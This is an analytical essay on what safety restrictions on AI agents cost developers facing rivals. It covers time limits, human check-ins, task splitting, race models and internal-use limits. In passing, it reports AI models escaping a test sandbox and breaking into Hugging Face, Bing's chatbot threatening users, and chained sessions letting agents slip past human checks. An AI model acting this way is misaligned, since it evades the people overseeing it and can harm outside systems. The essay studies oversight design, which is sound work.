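A time limit has to specify whether it covers each agent or the whole run. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching biological data and used 210 million tokens. That is only about 220,000 tokens per agent, so each one probably worked for much less than 21 hours. A 30-minute limit on each agent might have made little difference, but the same limit on the whole run would have ended it more than 20 hours early.

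### What a 30-minute limit would cut

Jellyfish's percentiles allow a rough estimate. The median session lasted 1 minute, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes, the 99th was 27 and the 99.9th was 94. Jellyfish calls these sessions but defines duration for turns, so the half-hour limit in this example is best understood as a limit on time without human input.

The table estimates the working time in 1,000 sessions. The estimates assume that between two published points, the share of sessions still running falls by a constant proportion each time session length doubles. The last row extends the same curve beyond 94 minutes.

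| Sessions, from shortest to longest | Number | Estimated average length | Total minutes | Minutes past the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 500 | 1 minute | 500 | 0 |
| Next 45% | 450 | 2.3 minutes | 1,032 | 0 |
| Next 4% | 40 | 13 minutes | 532 | 0 |
| Next 0.9% | 9 | 43 minutes | 384 | 117 |
| Longest 0.1% | 1 | 205 minutes | 205 | 175 |
| All | 1,000 | 2.7 minutes | 2,653 | 292 |

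The half-hour limit affects only about 0.8% of sessions, but it cuts 292 of 2,653 minutes, or 11% of all working time. The share of time is much larger because the affected sessions are the longest ones, and the longest of them takes as much time as 205 of the shortest sessions.

The 11% estimate depends heavily on the length of that one session, which is a guess. If no session ran longer than 94 minutes, the limit would cut about 7% of working time. If the longest 0.1% of sessions averaged eight hours, it would cut about 19%.

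Agents spend some of that time waiting. Jellyfish examined a few of the longest runs and found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests and builds to finish, and another that checked something every ten minutes and produced nothing. Work on user interfaces and data pipelines ran long mainly because of such waits, while work on login and access systems involved the least waiting. A limit that counted only active minutes would cut off less work and protect almost as well, because an agent doesn't take actions while it waits.

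Working time may also overstate how much output a limit on turn length would prevent. The longest 0.1% of turns take up nearly 8% of the time but account for at most about 2% of commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code). Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive, which is true per turn. Turns in the longest 0.1% averaged 0.404 commits, compared with 0.020 for turns in the shortest 90%. But in 1,000 turns, the shortest 900 would together produce 18 commits, and the longest one would produce 0.4.

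Comparing the number of commits doesn't settle the matter, because commits vary widely in size and value. Long turns with little human involvement added a net average of about 11,800 lines of code, 11 times as many as long turns with close supervision. Customers may value one large new feature more than twenty small corrections, or they may have to spend time removing code they didn't need.

### Where the money is

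Revenue would be a better guide to value, but Anthropic doesn't publish it by how long its models run, or even by product. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from an amended version that third-quarter revenue rose to $17 billion, though growth slowed and the company made an operating loss. The filing divides revenue by how customers pay. For the first nine months of the year, Sacra gives $26.3 billion (79%) from usage charges and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Usage charges include both single chatbot answers and overnight agent runs.

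Spending per user suggests that agents bring in a large part of this money. Business users who don't have Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spend about 20 times as much, or $1,500, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, an analysis of the filing on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A heavy user may run one agent for hours or start hundreds of two-minute jobs, and a time limit would affect only the long runs.

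In February 2026, Anthropic put its total revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. Claude Code as a whole contributed over $2.5 billion of that, or about 18%. The share from all agents was higher, because other companies also build agents on Claude and pay Anthropic usage charges.

These numbers give a rough range for the revenue that the 30-minute limit puts at risk. Suppose revenue from agents is spread evenly over their working time, and 11% of that time falls past the limit. If agents bring in 18% of revenue, the limit puts 2% of revenue at risk. If all usage charges come from agents, it puts about 9% at risk. Neither figure accounts for what customers would do instead, and much of the revenue could be recovered if they told the agent to continue. But the true figure could be higher than 9% if customers give their most valuable work to the agents that run longest.

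A limit would also save some computing, which is worth more when the developer is short of it. Anthropic blamed most of the third quarter's fall in profit margins on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to Sacra. In a quarter like that, a limit on long runs could free machines for other customers. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) points out that Anthropic's contracts include minimum payments however little capacity it uses, so a limit saves much less when machines stand idle. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage without a multiyear commitment, so revenue from long runs could disappear quickly.

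Anthropic is clearly planning for more delegation. It calls agents that do complex, multi-step work alongside people "Virtual Collaborators", according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). One of them, Claude Cowork, reads files and operates office software. Anthropic released it as a preview in January 2026, and according to the filing, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. In September the company began merging it with the ordinary Claude chat, so a user can go from asking a question to handing over a long task in the same conversation.

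Not all of this requires long runs. Users can schedule recurring work, and an agent that spends five minutes on invoices every morning for a year would never reach a 30-minute limit. Claude Code also became more valuable without typical turns getting longer. Anthropic estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace and found the average rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, though a typical session still had only about four turns. Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while people used the agent more to run software, analyse data and write documents.

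### Splitting a long job into short ones

If customers can divide long jobs into short ones without losing much, a time limit does little harm. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence that this can work. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This version took more than a million steps. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong will typically fail within the first hundred or so.

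Meyerson and colleagues divided the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks and had models vote on the answer to each. They also discarded answers with warning signs so that several attempts would be less likely to share the same mistake. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

The table shows how sharply a simple majority vote reduces errors, assuming that each attempt at a step is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others.

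| Attempts at each step | How often the majority is wrong | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

Making nine attempts and taking a vote needs about nine times the computing of a single attempt, but it can make a job that was almost sure to fail almost sure to succeed. The benefit shrinks quickly if the attempts aren't independent. If all nine models misread the puzzle in the same way, the vote gives the same wrong answer.

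The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide into steps, because a known procedure determines every move and each move depends only on the current position of the discs. Repairing a shop's refund program is harder to divide, because the best next step depends on what earlier attempts revealed. Two good programmers might also choose different steps, so a vote could be split even when nobody has made a mistake.

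*Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (2024), a guide for people who build agents, warns that splitting a job into smaller pieces isn't always better. It recommends dividing the job gradually and testing which pieces the model can handle consistently. Someone has to repeat this testing for each new kind of job.

Long jobs in which each part depends on the one before are the hardest to split. GPT-5-mini completed only 16% of He and colleagues' multi-session tasks, even with full transcripts of the earlier parts. A 77% success rate on each of a task's seven parts would produce that result if the parts were equally hard and independent. But the researchers didn't test the model on the same tasks in one long session, so splitting them may not have caused the low completion rate.

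When a time limit splits a job into sessions, important information can be lost at each handover. An eight-hour job under a 30-minute limit has 15 handovers. If each handover has a 98% chance of passing on everything important, the chance that nothing important is lost across all 15 is 74%. At 95% per handover, it falls to 46%. A company that wants an agent to check 500 contracts for a missing clause loses almost nothing by splitting the job, because no contract depends on the result of another.

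Waiting periods are good places to split a long run. An agent can start a long set of tests, write down what it expects and end its session. Ordinary software can start a new session when the results arrive. The three-hour run that Jellyfish found might have become two short ones with a single handover.

But splitting work into separate sessions can defeat the purpose of the limit. If software starts each new session automatically, successive agents still work all night without anyone checking, and they can pass a plan along in their notes. A developer who wants people to stay involved has to require a person's approval between sessions, which takes far more time than an automatic handover.

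Splitting long jobs among short sessions is more useful to a developer who limits training instead. The developer could train a model only on short tasks, as Carlsmith suggested, and still sell long jobs. The million-step result is encouraging for this approach. Jellyfish's figures can't show what a model trained this way would lose, because the training might also make it worse at the first half-hour of a long job. For instance, it might choose a quick plan that causes trouble on the third day.

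### What check-ins cost

Suppose a person needs five minutes to read what an agent has done and decide whether it may continue. (This number is invented, as are the check-in numbers below that have no source.) With a 30-minute limit, an eight-hour job needs 15 check-ins, which take 75 minutes of the person's time. A one-hour limit reduces this to seven check-ins and 35 minutes.

Check-ins delay work longer when nobody is available to do them. An agent that starts at six in the evening stops for a five-minute check-in at half past six, then waits until nine the next morning for someone to do it. A customer who wanted the work done overnight loses fourteen and a half hours. A developer could reduce this delay by letting customers name a colleague in another time zone to do the check-in, or by letting the agent switch to a different job while it waits.

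Check-ins also limit how many agents one person can run. Each agent works for 30 minutes and then waits while the person spends five minutes on it, so one person can keep at most seven agents busy, and doing so takes all of their time. For a company that planned to have each engineer direct twenty agents, this limit matters much more than the delay to any one job.

Approving every action would take even more of the user's time. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from the user led to about ten actions. A typical session had four prompts, so a user who approved every action would make about 40 decisions. At ten seconds each, they would take nearly seven minutes. Skilled users would have the most to approve, because an expert's prompt leads to about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice's.

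People may also stop reading what they approve. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its records are consistent with it. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Approvals become impractical on the tasks where a mistake could do the most harm. Claude classified the records to produce these percentages, and Anthropic found that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

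Many long jobs already contain pauses that could serve as check-ins. Claude Code stops to ask the user a question more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. When Claude stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 11% of stops are requests for approval or confirmation. If the time limit restarts whenever a person gives a real answer, it adds no extra interruptions to these conversations. But a limit can't rely entirely on these pauses, because a model could avoid attention by asking fewer questions.

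Developers could also require a person's approval only for irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic estimates that these make up 0.8% of agents' actions on its developer platform. At that rate, an agent that takes 40 actions per session would need approval about once every three sessions. This rule would interrupt customers far less than a timer, but it would miss harm that builds up through many small, reversible changes that nobody notices.

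### Whether the limit will become more expensive

A check-in isn't a pure loss, because it can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Suppose a check-in takes c hours, an agent makes λ serious errors per hour of work, and everything it does between an error and the next check-in is wasted. On average, an error happens halfway between check-ins. With a limit of L hours, the time lost for each hour of work is then roughly

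**c / L + λL / 2**

The first term is the time spent on check-ins and the second is the wasted work. The total is lowest when L = √(2c / λ). The next table uses the same five-minute check-in and gives an hour of a person's time the same weight as an hour of an agent's work.

| Serious errors | Best interval between check-ins | Time lost at the best interval | Time lost with a 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
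| One every 2 hours | 35 minutes | 29% | 29% |
| One every 8 hours | 1 hour 9 minutes | 14% | 20% |
| One every 32 hours | 2 hours 19 minutes | 7% | 17% |

A 30-minute limit wastes almost no extra working time for the least reliable agent, because a sensible customer would check it about that often anyway. For the most reliable agent, the same limit wastes an extra 10% of working time, and the agent's owner pays for check-ins that hardly ever find anything. A person's hour usually costs much more than an agent's, which makes the best interval between check-ins longer and the limit more expensive.

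Agents seem to be getting more reliable. Anthropic's staff have intervened less often while succeeding more often, and the time horizons METR measures have been doubling every few months. If that continues, a fixed limit that hardly restricts useful work today could become a serious handicap within a year or two, and the developer would have to raise it or accept a growing loss.

Customers' budgets, however, are a reason to limit how long a model works on its own. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some organisations have already cut back because usage charges were too high, and advises others to avoid long contracts. Forrester expects Anthropic to focus in the near term more on making Claude Code cheaper to run than on making it more capable. A customer worried about the bill may welcome an agent that stops after half an hour and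 shows what it has done.

The cost that worries these customers comes mostly from tokens. Anthropic charges only $0.08 per active hour to host an agent, so ten hours add 80 cents to the bill. Token costs are also falling, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. With that reduction, the same budget pays for two-thirds more work. Budgets may therefore keep jobs short for a while, but in the long run, the work of checking results is a stronger reason to expect short jobs. That work is shrinking more slowly than token costs, especially in law, medicine or finance, where there is no code to run and checking an answer may take nearly as much expertise as producing it.

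In early 2026, Anthropic released a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates text 2.5 times as quickly. If an agent spends all its time generating text, it can do as much work in 30 minutes of fast mode as in 75 minutes at normal speed. A time limit then restricts customers less, but it also lets the agent do more between check-ins. To keep the amount of unsupervised work the same, a developer would have to limit actions or tokens instead of minutes, and customers would then gain nothing from the extra speed.

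## How much cost one developer can bear while rivals are unrestricted

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can give up some of its lead for safety and still have the best product. If a restriction sets the developer back by more than its lead, customers have a reason to leave, though they may take months to do it. The leading developers are now so close that even a mild restriction could make the one that adopts it fall behind.

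### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this pressure. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

1. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s wins the race and builds its AI.
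4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures enmity. At 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

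If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, all n teams choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

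**s = μ / (en)**

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, how safe the leader can be depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. To catch a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, and its expected payoff from winning would then also be s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it, so it has no reason to cut corners as long as s is at most Δ/e. This limit doubles if the leader's margin doubles, and it falls to zero if the leader has no margin.

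The table applies the model's formulas to the case where μ is 2 and e is 1.

| Teams | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Knowing rivals' capabilities also increases the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to hurry. Secrecy isn't an easy remedy, though. Armstrong and colleagues point out that it can get in the way of the trust teams need to reach any agreement.

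### What changes when customers keep buying

The race in the model ends when one team wins, but in the AI market several companies sell models at the same time, and one that falls behind can still earn a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals' for a while around the third quarter of 2026. Yet the company's revenue rose by 47% that quarter, from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion, according to figures from Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue had risen by 144% the quarter before, so weaker models may have slowed Anthropic's growth, but they didn't stop it, and some of the slowdown may have been seasonal.

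*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) suggests that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead but there is no finish line. Companies still have a reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them is small, because the first to market can keep its methods secret, hire scarce researchers and win customers who find it hard to switch. But a later entrant can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies have little reason to rush if being first brings little advantage.

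In the race model, a team suffers for low safety only if there is a disaster, but a careless company can also lose repeat customers, damage its reputation, face lawsuits or bring regulation on itself. Askell and colleagues doubt that these risks are enough, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. The problem is especially acute for limits on autonomy or memory, because customers notice at once when an agent stops after half an hour but can't see that the limit made a disaster less likely.

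The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Some restrictions in earlier sections, such as hiding tools that an agent doesn't need, have no downside or improve the product.

The assumption of a single winner could still become realistic. If models speed up AI research enough, the company with the best model will improve fastest, and a small lead will grow. Askell and colleagues note that a leader might then get far enough ahead to undermine its competitors. A developer that expected this would fear a three-month delay much more than the loss of three months' sales.

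### When rivals have reason to hold back together

Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which each company would be more cautious if it could count on the others to do the same. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, when they all gain a lot if everyone cooperates, when a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by cheating, and when they all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

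An invented example with two developers shows how these interact. Each number is the value of a restriction to the first developer, counting both profit and safety.

| | The rival restricts | The rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The first developer restricts | 8 | 2 |
| The first developer doesn't | 10 | 4 |

The first developer does better without the restriction whether the rival adopts it (10 instead of 8) or not (4 instead of 2). The rival faces the same choice, so both go unrestricted and get 4 each, although each would get 8 if both adopted the restriction.

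If the payoff from cheating falls from 10 to 7, the restriction is worth keeping as long as the rival keeps it too. The first developer should then restrict if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two thirds. If the payoff from restricting alone also rises from 2 to 3, that threshold falls to one half. Developers therefore need less trust in their rivals when a restriction puts them at less of a disadvantage.

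Companies can change some of these numbers. Askell and colleagues suggest correcting false beliefs about the race, doing safety research together, letting outsiders inspect more of the work, and rewarding companies that meet high standards.

### Comparing the cost with the lead

If a developer leads its best rival by l months and a restriction delays it by m months, then without any cooperation its restricted product is still the best on the market when m is smaller than l. When m is larger, the product is m − l months behind.

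The delay from a fixed cap on the length of task a model can do grows by a month every month, as an earlier section showed. A developer with a three-month lead and a cap that delays it by one month at first would lose its lead after two months, assuming its rival keeps pace. If time horizons double every 131 days, a cap at half of today's horizon would immediately delay the same developer by about 4.3 months, putting it behind its rival.

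Customers don't all leave on the day a better product appears. They have contracts and half-finished projects, and their staff know the old tool. If half of those who want to leave have done so after h months, and the rest keep leaving at the same rate, then the share of revenue lost after T months behind is

**q × (1 − 2^(−T/h))**

where q is the share of revenue that comes from customers who would eventually leave over a gap of that size. The table gives the part in brackets, which is the proportion of these customers who have gone.

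| Half have switched after | Gone after 3 months behind | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 98% | Nearly all |
| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 12 months | 16% | 29% | 50% |

For example, if customers who bring in 30% of revenue would leave over the gap, being six months behind costs the developer about 22% of its revenue if half of them switch within three months, and about 9% if it takes a year for half of them to switch. But the habits and contracts that slow customers' departure will also slow their return once the developer lifts the restriction.

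Nobody has published a good estimate of h, but some evidence suggests that it is short, at least for large customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports from the company's S-1 that customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Spending that rises this fast can presumably fall fast too. A customer can also keep its account and send a rival only the jobs that the restricted model does worse. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that even talk of restraint can unsettle buyers, after both Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down.

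The lead l between the top developers is small and changes hands. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), three sources told reporters in September 2026 that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. For a company in that position, l is about zero or negative, and any restriction that customers notice puts the company further behind.

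The gap to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. These estimates are old for this field, but they suggest how large a setback the leading developers could bear together. If all of them kept the same restriction, their customers' best alternative would be a model about three to seven months behind. Halving the time horizon would set the developers back 4.3 months, a figure that is rising, and so would use up much or all of that lead.

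A developer would probably not run out of money first. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that a company's finance chief model a 90-day delay before every launch, as a stress test. In a crude version using Anthropic's figures, a delay that pushed all its growth back by one quarter would have kept third-quarter revenue at $11.6 billion, a shortfall of $5.4 billion. That is about 4% of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says the company has on hand. The estimate assumes that all growth comes from new models, which overstates the loss, but it also leaves out customers who never come back. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, so a lasting loss of growth would hurt much more than a single bad quarter.

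### Giving up autonomy altogether

The largest restriction would be to build only AI systems that answer questions and leave all action to people. Writers on AI risk call such systems "tools" rather than "agents", and disagree about whether a developer that built only tools could compete.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs, which only give advice, couldn't compete with agents, which act on their own. An agent is faster and cheaper because it doesn't have to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. Agents should also be better at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and where to use their computing power. If so, a company that sold only tool AIs would be at a disadvantage even with customers who only wanted advice.

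Some of the evidence in earlier sections fits Branwen's second reason. Claude Opus 4.8 built far worse simulations when it couldn't run them and look at the results. But an agent that runs its own tests for ten minutes has the advantage Branwen describes, and it doesn't need long-term goals or memory of earlier sessions to do that.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposes an alternative built around that kind of limited agent. It is a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might design a circuit, another test it, and another develop new services. Together they could do everything a single very capable agent could, without any one system pursuing broad goals of its own. Drexler's services may take actions, so he disagrees with Branwen only about how much value is lost by dividing a large job among services.

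As with splitting work under a time limit, that loss is small for jobs like checking contracts and large for long repairs. Customers could also rebuild the agent by having software pass each service's results straight to the next. The combined services could then pursue a long-term aim with nobody checking them, even though each service is bounded. Drexler's approach can probably keep most of the commercial value, but its safety depends on who connects the services and how.

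Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would go further than Drexler. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part produces theories to account for the available data, and another uses them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The design deliberately leaves out situational awareness and persistent goals. It therefore excludes much of what this proposal would withhold, and does so in the design of the system instead of through a setting that a sales team could change.

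Such a system could be useful without outcompeting agents in the market. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. A developer could then keep selling agents and would bear only the expense of running the checks and the consequences of their mistakes. But even if the guardrail wrongly blocked only 1% of harmless actions, an agent that took 40 such actions in a session would be wrongly blocked at least once in about a third of its sessions.

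In 2026 Bengio extended the proposal to try to turn the Scientist AI into a capable agent. If that works, it would answer Branwen, because the safer system would no longer have to give up acting. It would also make the safety argument harder to make, since an agent working on a long task needs some record of what it has done and some knowledge of where it is.

The more practical objection is that the design may arrive too late. Companies already sell agents built in the ordinary way, and each month of use brings them revenue and experience that a new design has to match. In the threshold, a safer agent that takes two years to match today's best models has an m of 24 months, far more than any developer's lead. This objection applies less to the guardrail, because a company can add it to agents it already sells.

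### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies have reasons to sound responsible in public and ambitious to investors. A filing with the US securities regulator is useful evidence because a company can face legal penalties for misleading statements in it. Anthropic's S-1, one such filing, describes competition, restraint and AI research together.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance that purpose against its shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally elect most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors would therefore struggle to force Anthropic to drop a restriction,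 but customers could still put pressure on it by taking their business elsewhere.

In the risk factors of its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, Mills reports, and warns that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. This doesn't show that the company would drop a particular restriction, since risk factors list what could go wrong and lawyers write them broadly.

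The filing also shows that Anthropic chose to delay pretraining a new model for over a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic warns that such interruptions may delay revenue and harm its competitive position. So a leading developer can bear a value of m above one month, at least once. But better security also protects Anthropic's own property, so this is weaker evidence that the company would accept the same delay for a restriction that mostly benefited others.

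Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic supported a general pause only if "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreed to stop on the same terms. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 the same way, concluding that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development on its own. That position makes sense under the threshold, because a developer with almost no lead gives up its place if it slows down alone, and may do little to reduce the total risk.

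Developers can also use the same reasoning to excuse almost anything, since each can point to the others. Anthropic's safety policy makes this harder. As Sharma explains, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve it.

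Anthropic also says in the S-1 that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In another on 10 November, it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. If the company believes this, it will find restrictions on the models its own researchers use harder to accept than restrictions on the models its customers use.

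### Restricting models inside the company

Restricting the models that a developer's own staff use doesn't reduce its sales at first, because customers still get the full product. But it slows research, which delays the next model.

This changes how the cost builds up. If the restricted developer does research at a fraction r of its rival's speed, it falls behind by

**T × (1 − r)**

months after T months. At 80% of the rival's speed, it loses 2.4 months in a year. A developer that started two months ahead could keep the restriction for ten months before the rival caught up. A restriction on the product with the same two-month lead and a cost of two months would use up the whole lead on the first day.

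The formula is too optimistic if better models speed up research further. The rival's better models then increase its research advantage, so r falls over time and the gap widens faster each month. In this case, a race with one winner describes the competition better than a market with many winners does, and a developer has the most reason to fear being second.

More staff and computing can make up for some of the lost speed, but not all of it. Besides the loss of machine-learning knowledge already described, limits on running time would hurt overnight experiments, and without memory, agents would repeat each other's failed attempts.

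The case for restricting internal use is still strong, because a misaligned model could do the most lasting harm there. Nolan quotes the S-1's warning that such a model could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". An agent that trains the next model could pass its faults on to every customer, not just the one business that a customer's own agent might damage.

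A developer can limit how far it falls behind its rivals by restricting models only in the riskiest work. If 10% of research time goes on jobs such as designing a successor's training or its safety tests, and restricted models make those jobs take twice as long, ten months of research takes eleven. After a year, the developer would be about one month behind.

Customers won't complain about an internal restriction, so a developer can adopt one without an argument with its sales team. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer still follows it, so the developer can quietly drop it when a rival gets ahead. Rivals who want to match the restriction can't know whether it is still in place unless outside evaluators work inside the company and can report what they see.

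## Restrictions that developers kept, dropped or tried to share

OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models in the summer and autumn of 2026, and people could keep using ChatGPT as before. When Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, users objected, and the company began to relax the limit after four days. These and a few similar cases are the best available evidence on whether developers keep restrictions that put them at a disadvantage. None of them directly tests withholding self-knowledge or memory, because no developer in these cases withheld either one to make a model easier to correct.

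### Limits that users would notice

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. In long conversations, it sometimes produced declarations of love for users or threats against them. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a turn is one question and its answer) and each user to 50 turns a day. It explained on the Bing blog that very long chats could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users asked for longer chats. Microsoft raised the limit to six turns on 21 February and to 30 by June.

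The 1% figure was a poor guide to the cost, just as the share of long runs is a poor guide to the cost of a time limit. Each new conversation began with an empty context window, so of all the cases, this one comes closest to withholding memory. But Microsoft wanted to prevent strange replies, and could raise the limit as it improved the model. Its announcements don't show how many users it lost.

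OpenAI never released its watermark for ChatGPT's text. The watermark slightly changes which words the model chooses, leaving a pattern that a reader wouldn't notice but a detector could find. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the watermark had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In a survey OpenAI ran in April 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't.

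That survey is a rare attempt to measure what a restriction would cost while rivals go without it. It measured only what people said they would do, and "less" could mean any amount. If those users had cut their use by a fifth, total use would have fallen by about 6%. Rivalry was only one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back. It also said that people could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translator, and that the watermark might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English isn't their first language. In another survey that month, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one, so many of them may have wanted the rule to apply to every product but not just to the one they used.

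### Promises with an exception for rivals

Developers' safety policies also take competitors' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger.

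In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a weaker one that takes its rivals' position into account. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

An exception like this does no harm until a developer uses it, but one careless developer can free all the others from their promises. If each of four developers had an independent 10% chance (an invented figure) of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 34%. The restriction may therefore be fairly weak across the industry even if it looks firm at each company.

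### Restrictions that lasted for a time

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to about 50 selected organisations instead of selling it to everyone. They could use it to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic chose to offer up to $100 million in free use, a figure that doesn't measure lost sales. It restricted access to Mythos without reducing the model's abilities, so the customers most likely to pay for it could still use the full model. In June Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale.

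OpenAI's pauses went further because they stopped work inside the company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment where it tests them, and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company then immediately stopped its leading models from doing any research job in which they could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of job separately before letting it resume.

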